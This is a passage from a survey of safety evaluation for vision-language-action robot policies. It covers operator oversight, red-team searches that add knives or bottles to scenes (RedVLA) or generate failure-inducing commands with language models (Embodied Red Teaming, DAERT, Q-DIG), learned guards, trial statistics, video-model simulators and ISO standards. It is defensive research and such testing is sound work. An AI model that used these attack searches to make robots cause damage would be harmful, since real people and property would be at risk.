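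These reports show that people steer the robot, but they are weak evidence of how well this works. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how often operators take over, how long they take to respond, how many robots each one handles, and who can see or keep the video. Factory figures can lack the same information, as Google's did for the Apollo 2 robots at Mercedes plants.

Promotional videos often don't disclose whether the robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labeled as autonomous, one was partly labeled, and five had no label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X.

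False alarms also affect privacy if each one opens a camera view to an operator. With the detector in the example, a household robot that did 30 jobs a day would call an operator about twice a day. In roughly three of every four calls, a stranger would look into the home when nothing had gone wrong.

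## Red-teaming with instructions and scenes

Before a policy is deployed, a red team looks for instructions or scenes in which it behaves unsafely, so that developers can retrain it, add a safeguard or keep it out of places it can't handle. Failure detectors and remote operators deal with problems that arise once the robot is at work.

Red teams for chatbots mostly write requests meant to elicit harmful answers, which testers can read without getting hurt. A robot can do damage even when nobody has requested anything harmful. For example, when a user asks it to put a bowl on a plate, its arm may knock over a wine bottle along the way. Li and colleagues add that physical damage may be irreversible and that an early mistake can cause further errors later in a long task. Thousands of trials with real knives and glass would be slow and dangerous, so red teams search mostly in simulation and run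 a few trials on hardware to confirm what they find. The searches described here look for failures that occur without an attacker, though people also attack robots on purpose.

### Adding one dangerous object

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, keep the command as it is and add a single object, such as a knife or a bottle, to a LIBERO scene. They look for the starting scene that solves

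maximize E[J_C] subject to E[J_R] ≥ δ

Here J_C is the total safety cost of a rollout, J_R is its task reward and δ is the least reward that counts as success. SafeVLA's training maximized reward under a limit on harm, whereas this red team maximizes harm but must keep the task feasible. Otherwise, it could bury the bowl under knives, which would show nothing about the policy.

The researchers check feasibility when they first place the object, and after that they move only this object. They argue that this always leaves a safe way to do the task, but the policy under test often fails. In one group of scenes, all six policies went for the dangerous object and none ever finished the task.

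RedVLA counts three kinds of cost:

- A state-level cost arises in a single moment, as when the gripper closes on a knife.
- A cumulative cost arises when a harmful event happens more often than a set limit, for example when the arm keeps striking an obstacle while it tries to open a drawer.
- A conditional cost arises when one event makes a later one dangerous. Putting a cloth on a stove, for instance, is a fire hazard only if the robot has already turned the stove on.

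The search has two stages. In the first, the program records where the gripper travels, grasps and shakes during ordinary runs, then places the object in one of those regions. Random positions worked consistently worse, and the object's orientation made little difference. In the second stage, the program runs the policy, then shifts the object about a centimeter towards the gripper's path or the place where it closed. It repeats this up to ten times and stops at the first violation.

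The table shows averages over ten groups of scenes.

| Policy | Violation rate | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

OpenVLA's lower rate comes mostly from the conditional costs, which it incurred in 23–28% of runs and the other five policies in 70–98%. This gap reflects failure at the tasks rather than caution. OpenVLA succeeded only 53.7% of the time on long tasks without any added hazard, and a robot that fails to turn on the stove can't then set fire to the cloth. In the other six groups of scenes, OpenVLA's violation rate averaged 91%.

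Within each family of models, the more skilled ones also did more harm, much as they did on HazardArena's twins. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but also had a higher violation rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following makes unsafe behavior more likely. It may also be easier to put a bottle in a skilled policy's way, because it repeats nearly the same path every time.

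A policy might also cause damage because an unfamiliar object makes the arm move erratically. To check this, the researchers counted a run as a collapse if the robot never interacted with any object involved in the task. Collapses made up only a small fraction of the unsafe runs for all six policies. In most of the other unsafe runs, the robot either finished the task or was at least working on it. This matters for oversight because a robot that carries a knife smoothly to the plate gives an onlooker, or a detector of erratic movement, little warning.

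### What a violation rate of 95% measures

The 95.5% for π0.5 is the search's success rate, not the chance of harm each time the robot runs. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 in the scenes they had found for it, a single run caused the violation 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five runs did so 87.7% of the time. The search's rate is probably higher because the search stops at the first violation, so one unlucky run is enough for it to succeed.

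Repeated attempts can produce a high rate by themselves. Suppose each run in a scene has a 30% chance of a violation and moving the object has no effect. The chance of at least one violation in ten runs is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The second stage changed π0.5's single-run violation rate little, since the first-stage scenes already caused a violation in 57.0% of single runs. On average across the six policies, refined scenes, including those refined on a different policy, raised this rate by about 10 percentage points. A developer can therefore start from another team's scenes.

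Even the 59.3% applies only to scenes chosen for their difficulty. It does not measure how often such scenes occur in kitchens, and they range from common ones, such as a bottle beside a plate, to unusual ones, such as a knife balanced on the rim of the bowl the robot has to pick up. Estimating everyday risk requires a sample of everyday scenes. Violation rates are better suited to comparing two versions of a policy, provided both face the same search with the same number of attempts.

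The hardware trials show that the behavior also occurs outside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on Franka arms. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and they succeeded over 90% of the time in ordinary conditions. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path. The robot grasped the knife in two tasks and knocked over cups in two, with violation rates above 80%. Each task had only ten trials, and eight violations in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

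### A guard trained on the unsafe runs

Red-teaming also gives developers a large supply of recorded unsafe runs, which they otherwise lack. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small recurrent network that takes in π0's internal vectors and gives a risk score at each step. If the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction, the guard halts the robot. The design resembles that of the failure detector SAFE, but the guard is trained to distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones rather than failed runs from successful ones. The training set includes safe runs in which the dangerous object was present, so the guard can't do well merely by detecting a knife.

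| Measure | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate without guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Violation rate with guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

On tasks from its training set, the guard cut the violation rate by 59.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. On new tasks it cut the rate by roughly half, and it reduced performance on ordinary work by more than twice as much as before. There were only two new tasks, both long LIBERO tasks, and their hazards came from the same predefined set of objects and violations as the training data. The test is therefore fair evidence that the guard works on new tasks, but it doesn't show whether the guard would detect a kind of danger that RedVLA never staged.

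The guard can only halt the arm, so if the gripper is already holding the knife, someone has to take it away. Zhang and colleagues note that the policies showed little ability to recover from danger, and they call for training in recovery as well as detection.

### Searching over phrasings

A red team can also leave the scene alone and vary the command. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated this search with a VLM, GPT-4o:

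1. The VLM receives a picture of the scene and a bare task name, such as "turn off light", and writes several sets of commands for that task that might be hard for a robot to understand.
2. The program keeps the set whose commands differ most from one another.
3. The robot tries each command in simulation.
4. The commands that failed go back into the VLM's prompt as examples, and the VLM writes more like them.

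The main target was 3D-Diffuser, a policy much smaller than today's VLAs. Its success rate fell from 90% to 53% on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with human-written training commands. On RLBench, where the training commands came from templates, it fell from 79% to 3%, and the VLM did this without feedback from failures. Many of the commands found on CALVIN also caused GR-1, a second policy not used in the search, to fail.

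The picture and the task name are meant to keep the commands feasible, but the procedure doesn't check whether they are. One command that made a policy fail was "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". It doesn't mention a drawer, so in a kitchen with several handles a person might fail too. The success rates also don't distinguish safe failures, such as a robot standing still because it doesn't understand the command, from harmful ones, such as a robot pulling the wrong drawer onto the floor.

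A search that rewards only failure tends to find one weak spot and repeat it. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) therefore use reinforcement learning to train a language model to find many different commands that fail. Their method, DAERT, reduced average success from 93.33% to 5.85%. A third-party summary of the paper, published by Failure First under the same title, lists three checks that keep the commands feasible. Each command must be well-formed English, score at least 0.6 for similarity of meaning to the original, and contain no more than 50 words.

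The check that a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning is loose. In one example, a command to put the milk in the basket became one that also told the robot to orient the carton correctly and disturb nothing else. People would understand the new command, but it requires more than the original. The fall to 5.85% is therefore good evidence that elaborate wording can make these policies fail, but weaker evidence about simple rewordings, which the paraphrase benchmarks test more directly.

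Failure First leaves out π0.5 because it carried out its tasks even when told to take no action. A policy that relies this heavily on the scene would easily pass a search over instruction phrasings.

In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to find commands that people might really use. Their method, Q-DIG, keeps the highest-scoring command it has found in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or needless step-by-step detail. A command's score is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate with it. The score peaks at 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time. It is zero when the robot always fails, because the command may then no longer describe the task.

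In a study with 40 people, Q-DIG's commands ranked as most human-like, with an average rank of 1.67 out of 3, compared with 2.10 for simple rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. Some still sound odd, such as "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", which made a robot miss a Coke can.

### Forecasting failures from edited photographs

Searches in simulation need a simulator that resembles the workplace, and building one can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, forecast failures from photographs instead. Their system, RoboART, works like this:

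1. It takes camera images from the start of ordinary runs and has an image generator change one thing, for example by adding a person near the table or making the light blue. A VLM discards edits that don't match the request.
2. It passes each edited image through the policy and measures how far the resulting internal vector lies from those of ordinary images. Beyond a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.
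3. It sets the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. Its forecast of success under the new condition is 1 minus the share of edited images that are anomalies.

Suppose a policy ordinarily succeeds 65% of the time. The threshold then marks 35% of ordinary images as anomalies. If it marks 90 of 100 images edited to show a higher table, the predicted success rate with the higher table is 10%.

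The researchers compared the forecasts with more than 500 trials on a real arm, using two grasping policies and twelve changed conditions. Raising the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. RoboART correctly forecast that the table would matter more. Forecast and measured success differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations, which measure how well the forecasts ordered the conditions, were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

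Majumdar and colleagues attribute gaps of roughly this size to noise, since each condition had only about 20 trials. That is plausible for the smaller gap. With 20 trials, the standard error is at most 11 points, so noise alone would produce an average gap of up to about 9 points. The 19-point gap therefore probably includes real forecasting errors. The method looks more reliable for choosing which conditions to test first than for deciding whether a robot is ready.

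Both policies were also specialists in grasping, and an operator pointed to the object instead of naming it, so the results are weak evidence of how a VLA interprets a command. RoboART can't forecast the effect of anything that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier cup, and its lighting edits left the shadows unchanged. It also forecasts task success rather than safety. The finding that a bystander hardly affected the grasping doesn't show how close the arm came to her.

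### Do the fixes carry over?

Once a red team has found a weakness, developers can train on it. Srikanth and colleagues paired Q-DIG's commands with existing demonstrations, so they didn't have to record new ones, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the result. They did the same with commands from Embodied Red Teaming. The table shows success on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The last two rows use commands that were absent from training.

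| Commands in the test | Before | Trained on Q-DIG commands | Trained on Embodied Red Teaming commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| New from Q-DIG | 63.9% | 88.9% | 76.4% |
| New from Embodied Red Teaming | 66.2% | 66.9% | 91.1% |

Each fix worked well against new commands from the same search. Training on Q-DIG's commands barely helped with commands from the other search, although both searches used the same VLM. The results for other policies were more even. With Q-DIG training, π0.5 gained 6 points on Q-DIG's commands and 8 or 9 on the others, and GR00T N1.6 gained about 20 on each but lost 12 on the original commands. On a real arm, successes on one unseen command for pushing the can rose from 0 in 10 to 7 in 10.

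*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with scenes. The method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colors. If the command mentions "the bowl next to the plate", a repair step moves the two close enough together for that description to stay true. The search looks for scenes that often make the policy fail and that produce different internal vectors, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness. The policy then trains on its own successful runs in those scenes.

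π0.5's success rate in new scenes from Q-DEG rose from 38.0% to 81.8%, but in scenes from a search for high failure rates alone, it rose only from 55.0% to 58.0%. OpenVLA-OFT improved much more on the second set, from 45.8% to 75.8%. π0-FAST barely improved on either set, and its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. Majumdar and colleagues got more consistent gains with real data. About an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts made their policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful under other colors of light and background.

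A developer who fixes the failures found by one search method can't assume that the fix covers failures another method would find. A sensible precaution is to keep one search method out of training and use it only for the final test. None of these three experiments measured harm, so they don't show whether a policy that learns to avoid bottles would be more careful with candles.

### When a search finds nothing

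If a developer runs a policy in 300 randomly chosen scenes and sees no violation, the true violation rate in such scenes is probably below 1%. Red-teaming doesn't support such a bound, because the red team doesn't choose scenes at random. But a red team can look directly for rare hazards that random testing would probably miss. A hazard present in one scene in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 random scenes.

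Red-teaming can find no failures even when a policy is unsafe. RedVLA counts only violations defined in advance, so a robot could ruin a laptop without raising the score if nobody had written a rule about laptops. The policy may also be too clumsy to reach the dangerous step, as OpenVLA often was, but the next version may reach it. Some searches skip the worst scenes by design. Q-DEG gives no credit to a scene in which all four test runs fail, because it needs successful runs to train on, but such a scene could be the one the robot's owner most needs to know about.

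If a search stalls against a policy with SimpleVLA-Guard, it may only have run out of scenes that worked against the policy alone, so the red team should start a new search with the guard switched on.

The search may also cover too little of the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect interactions between models, users and their surroundings. In a household robot, the planner might turn "clear the table" into "put the candle in the cupboard" while the candle is still burning. A red team that tested only the VLA would find no fault if the VLA followed that instruction correctly.

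## Evaluating robot policies in the physical world

Developers still have to check a red team's simulation findings on a real robot. Real trials are slow because a person has to reset the scene and watch every run. Researchers therefore usually judge a policy on only 20 to 30 runs (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, *AnyRank*, 2026).

If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A policy with a true success rate of 68% would still succeed in 18 or more of 20 runs about once in every 40 such evaluations. Comparisons between policies are even less reliable. If two policies both have a true success rate of 80%, their scores over 20 runs will differ by at least 20 percentage points, such as 90% versus 70%, in about one comparison in six.

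Rare harms take far more runs to rule out. If a robot completes 300 runs without an injury, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below about 1% per run. At a 1% rate, the chance of 300 runs without an injury is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a home where the robot does 30 jobs a day, a rate just under 1% would mean about two injuries a week.

Running more trials doesn't remove bias. If a team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the lighting changes along with the policy. A cup placed two centimeters closer to the arm may be easier to grasp. An evaluator who helped build the new policy may also unintentionally put the cup in easier positions when testing it, or count a nearly closed drawer as closed.

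### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

The Toyota Research Institute's large behavior model (LBM) team designed a set of trials to deal with these problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real-world runs. An LBM is a policy trained on many tasks, in this case on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. To test whether that broad training helps, the team compared LBMs with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

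The evaluators ran the policies in bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting arrangement of objects, in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. A change in the light during the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. Before each run, the evaluator moved the objects until they matched a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Each policy got 50 runs per task in each condition, which still leaves a standard error of about seven percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

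Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people later checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, including some from earlier rounds of testing, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. An error of that size hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, but it would make it hard to measure a harm that happens once in 1,000 runs.

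Broad training helped once the team fine-tuned the LBM on the task being tested. On three familiar real tasks in ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned LBM was statistically better than the single-task policy on two and statistically indistinguishable from it on the third. For setting a breakfast table, an LBM fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the LBM never beat the single-task policy on a real task by a statistically significant margin. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have worsened the results without fine-tuning.

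On five long new tasks, such as fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, success rates distinguished the two kinds of policy in only two cases, even with 50 trials each. The share of intermediate steps completed distinguished them in four. Counting steps gets more information from each trial, which is valuable when trials are expensive. But the intervals describe only the particular networks tested, and training again on the same data might have produced a better or worse policy.

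### Pairwise comparisons across laboratories

Running a policy fifty times on one task in one laboratory reveals little about how it would perform in a kitchen elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, and controlled only the comparison within each scene. All the evaluators used the same kind of Franka arm. For each comparison, a central server assigned two policies at random, and the evaluator saw only the network addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator wrote a command, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and stated a preference.

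To turn such preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

Two policies of equal ability each win half the time, and a policy whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. A program finds the abilities that best fit all the results, so it can rank two policies even if they were never compared in the same scene. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that both policies fail gives little information about which is better.

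The study collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To produce a reference ranking by average progress, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all. The pairwise results matched this ranking more closely than did a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The setup somewhat favored RoboArena's pairwise method, because the reference used the same scenes and tasks, while the conventional test used different ones.

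Preferences are also a poor measure of safety. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, and a faster arm may pass too close to a glass. RoboArena checked safety separately. Before a policy entered the pool, a specially trained evaluator ran it on a few tasks in a few scenes, ready to intervene. This protects the laboratories' robots from obvious faults, but a few runs are unlikely to reveal rare ones.

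### Stopping early without inflating the error

Stopping a comparison as soon as one policy is clearly better would save a lot of work, but repeating an ordinary significance test until it finds a winner is unsound. If a researcher applies a test with a 5% error rate ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner rises to about 19%. Running a few more trials after a disappointing result also raises this chance.

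A sequential test allows for the repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for comparing a new policy with an old one:

1. The researcher chooses the maximum number of runs per policy and the total chance of error she will accept. With 50 runs and 5%, STEP releases an equal part of that error budget, 0.1 percentage points, after each run.
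2. Before any trials, a program considers every pair of success counts that could arise, such as 16 for the new policy and 9 for the old. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good.
3. The program marks as many of these pairs as it can as stopping points, while keeping the chance of a false winner within the budget released so far. After 19 runs, that budget is 1.9%.
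4. The researcher runs both policies, looks at the counts after each run and stops when she reaches a marked pair. If she never does, she declares no winner.

In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 92% of 50 runs and an undertrained version in 56%. STEP would have stopped after 19 runs of each, saving more than 60% of the runs. Two VLAs tested on putting a carrot on a plate were much closer, at 68% and 76%. After 100 runs of each, neither STEP nor the other sequential tests could establish which policy was better. An ordinary fixed-size test would need about 500 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Many of the small improvements that researchers report from 20 or 50 runs may therefore be noise.

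Ranking more policies raises the chance of wrongly declaring one better than another, because there are more pairs to compare. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error equally among the pairs. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so with a 10% limit each pair gets less than 0.5%, and meeting such a strict standard takes many runs. AnyRank, a method by Badithela and colleagues, reassigns a pair's share to the undecided pairs as soon as the evidence settles that pair. It also chooses the next run that is likely to be most useful. For four RoboArena policies, AnyRank halved the number of runs needed for a complete ranking.

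Badithela and colleagues also reanalyzed a larger set of RoboArena results. After 5,106 runs of seven policies, there wasn't enough evidence to separate the top five from one another. The Bradley–Terry methods still ranked all seven, and their rankings changed as more data arrived. A leaderboard that showed the five as tied would better inform a buyer choosing among them.

### RoboColosseum's results in 2026

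*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest successor so far, pays full-time operators to run the trials. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they made 5,699 blind pairwise comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They used several kinds of robot and tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

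The general-purpose models competed well with the VLAs. Of 901 direct comparisons, they made more progress in 394, made less in 265, and tied in the rest. But all the systems usually failed. None completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening and closing things. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

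The researchers fine-tuned each VLA on the same 100 demonstrations per task, then ran it 25 times on each task. π0.5 averaged 84% on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. It succeeded every time on three of the two-armed robot's five tasks, although 25 successes in 25 runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. No policy completed any of five tasks on a Unitree G1 humanoid, so success on one robot is weak evidence of success on another.

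The rankings also changed. Among the five VLAs on the Franka arm, π0.5 came last without fine-tuning and first with it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two tests used different tasks and starting models. Even so, a buyer can't safely use a ranking of policies tested without fine-tuning to pick the one that will learn a particular job best.

A stable ranking took many trials. Rankings based on random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs, and agreement rose to 95% with about 4,800 comparisons. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so 90% agreement leaves about three in the wrong order. When the most uncertain pairs were tested next, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for 90% agreement. On the cheapest robot, the SO-101 arm, rankings from two halves of the sites agreed on 59% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

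The runs that operators cut short are the most informative about safety. In the fine-tuning tests, operators could end any run that risked damaging the robot or the objects. They abandoned one policy's drawer task after a single run and another's microwave task after nine. The runs they stopped, and the remaining runs that never took place, scored zero. The paper marks both cases in its results, but its averages don't distinguish a policy that harmlessly misses a cup from one that nearly breaks the microwave. Reporting safety stops as a separate rate would require no extra tests and would give developers a measure of near misses.

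### Running a policy inside a video model

Evaluators can reduce the number of physical runs by letting the policy act in an imagined scene. The scene comes from a video model, which is a kind of world model. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, did this at Google DeepMind. They fine-tuned Veo 2, the company's video generator, on recordings of robots, and used it to test VLAs for a two-armed robot:

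1. The first image is real. It combines the views from four cameras: one above, one at the side and one on each wrist.
2. The policy receives this image and the command, and outputs a one-second chunk of movements.
3. The video model receives the image and the robot poses that those movements would produce, and generates the next frames for all four cameras.
4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses its next movements. The cycle continues for eight seconds.
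5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Unlike RoboART, which forecasts trouble from the first image alone, this method can show a policy starting well and then going wrong.

Choromanski and colleagues checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked eight versions of the policy in nearly the right order, based on tests with 80 combinations of scene and command, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. A developer could use such results to choose the better of two versions, but not to tell a customer how often the robot will succeed.

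They then used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects for comparison. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that soft toys would affect its performance least and an unfamiliar object most. The videos also showed why the unfamiliar object had this effect. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead, as one would expect from a scene prior.

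The study uses mean maximum rank violation to measure how well the simulator ranks conditions by success rate. If two conditions have real success rates of 70% and 60% but the simulator reverses their order, the violation is 0.10. The score is the average of each condition's worst violation. For the edited scenes it was 0.06, so the simulator misordered only conditions with fairly similar success rates. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a few conditions.

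### How well newer video models match reality

Two studies from 2026 report closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each from the first images of RoboArena's real trials. A VLM gave each run 0 to 5 points for progress, so a policy still got credit for a good grasp if a video error later made the object vanish. Generating and scoring the runs took about 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six RoboArena policies on 90 sessions each. Its video model received a sequence of movements for each session and only had to predict their results. That is easier than RoboWorld's task, where an error in one frame can lead the policy to choose a different movement next.

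Badithela and colleagues got much worse results from a video model's predictions for six RoboArena policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested its own video model and a publicly available one on eight policies, using the LIBERO simulator rather than real robots as the reference.

| Source of the predictions | Policies | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Real leaderboard | 0.989 |
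| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real success rates | 0.983 |
| Badithela and colleagues | 6 | Real progress | 0.05 |
| *PrimeSim*, own model | 8 | Simulated success rates | 0.99 |
| *PrimeSim*, public model | 8 | Simulated success rates | 0.91 |

The studies' results differ partly because they compared different sets of policies. The six in Badithela and colleagues' test had similar real scores, with average progress between 35% and 46%. A high correlation is harder to get when policies are about equally good than when some are excellent and others hopeless. Developers mostly need help comparing similar policies, since they can recognize a hopeless one after a few runs.

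Correlation also does not reflect errors that affect every policy in the same way. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. The public model in *PrimeSim* had a correlation of 0.91, but it underestimated the strongest policy's 85.0% success rate by 18.3 percentage points and the next two policies' rates by 12.7 and 12.0 points.

Other models instead overestimate how often weak policies succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared videos with simulated runs and found that an ordinary video model sometimes showed the task completed after the robot had missed its grasp. By the study's fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Further training on the effects of alternative movements reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

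In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a video model good at evaluating robot policies. They compared seven models on eight tasks, and people judged whether each generated run ended like the real one. How faithfully a model followed the robot's movements over a long run mattered more than how realistic its frames looked. A realistic video in which the cup moves to the shelf by itself is useless for testing, because the policy would get credit for something it didn't do.

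Long runs are difficult because small errors accumulate as the model builds each new frame on frames it generated earlier. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained their model partly on its own imperfect frames. They also mixed in frames based on real recordings to keep the model from losing the link between a movement and its result.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Each new policy therefore still needs physical trials, even if the simulator ranked earlier policies correctly.

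### Testing dangers without staging them

Video models are attractive for safety tests because nobody has to be put at risk. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to ordinary scenes, then had a second model discard any case that could be judged from the command alone. For example, a planner can refuse an order to pour bleach on a computer without knowing how the arm would move. The researchers kept cases that depended on both the image and the command, and in which the policy's choice of object, place or path would determine whether anyone got hurt.

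In one case, a person's hand was near a red block and the command was "Quick, grab the red block!" The imagined gripper reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the policy closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

These two cases are good evidence that the method can find real dangers. The paper doesn't report how often the simulator predicts harm that doesn't happen, or misses harm that does. Misses are the more serious concern. Contact with small objects was one of the model's weak points, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Injuries usually involve contact, so the simulator may be least reliable in the situations where accuracy matters most for safety testing. Eight seconds is also too short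 to show a robot leaving a pan on a hot stove and moving away.

To measure how often a simulator misses unsafe behavior, a developer could take real runs in which a robot did something unsafe with harmless props, start the simulator from the same first images, and count how often the unsafe behavior fails to appear. Repeating the test with safe runs would give the rate of false alarms.

### Hourly failure rates in safety standards

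Makers of industrial machinery use a much stricter scale than a success rate. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens a gate. It assigns them a performance level from "a" to "e" according to how often they may fail dangerously per hour of use. The last column of the table shows how many hours without a dangerous failure it would take to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that the rate of dangerous failures is below each level's upper limit.

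| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Level d is a common requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots. A single robot would need over 340 years of continuous operation to reach 3 million hours, and a fleet of 100 would need more than three years. Running 300 two-minute trials takes only 10 hours. If nobody is hurt in that time, the injury rate could still be as high as 0.3 per hour. RoboColosseum's founders have promised academic teams 10,000 hours of free testing. Even if all of it went to one policy without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would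 be 3 in 10,000 per hour, three times the limit for level a.

The two kinds of number measure slightly different things. A dangerous failure under ISO 13849-1 means that a safety function doesn't work when needed, and an injury follows only if a person is also in the way. Engineers calculate the level from known component failure rates, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, rather than running a machine for centuries to prove it.

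That calculation works for a relay or a force sensor, but not for a VLA that mistakes a hand for a block, because no component has broken and nobody has tabulated how often such mistakes happen. This is a strong reason to stop the arm with a separate, simpler system that engineers can rate. Like a safety filter, though, that system covers only the dangers it can detect.

### Robot standards and European law

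ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second part covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The new edition has more detailed requirements for safety functions and includes guidance on robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. The company that installs the robot has to assess the risks of the intended task. This is a finite job for a welding arm, but a generalist policy accepts any sentence as a command, so the installer would have to either restrict the commands or assess hazards for tasks that nobody has listed.

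ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people move. It is closer to a household robot's work, but it long predates VLAs. Cutting the power is a normal way to make a machine safe, but a humanoid that loses power while balancing may fall on somebody. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

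Standards are mostly voluntary, but the law can make them matter. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A system that learns to recognize people and stops the arm could be one of these. The wording is less clear about a network whose maker fixes the weights before sale, and a manufacturer could argue that such a network doesn't evolve.

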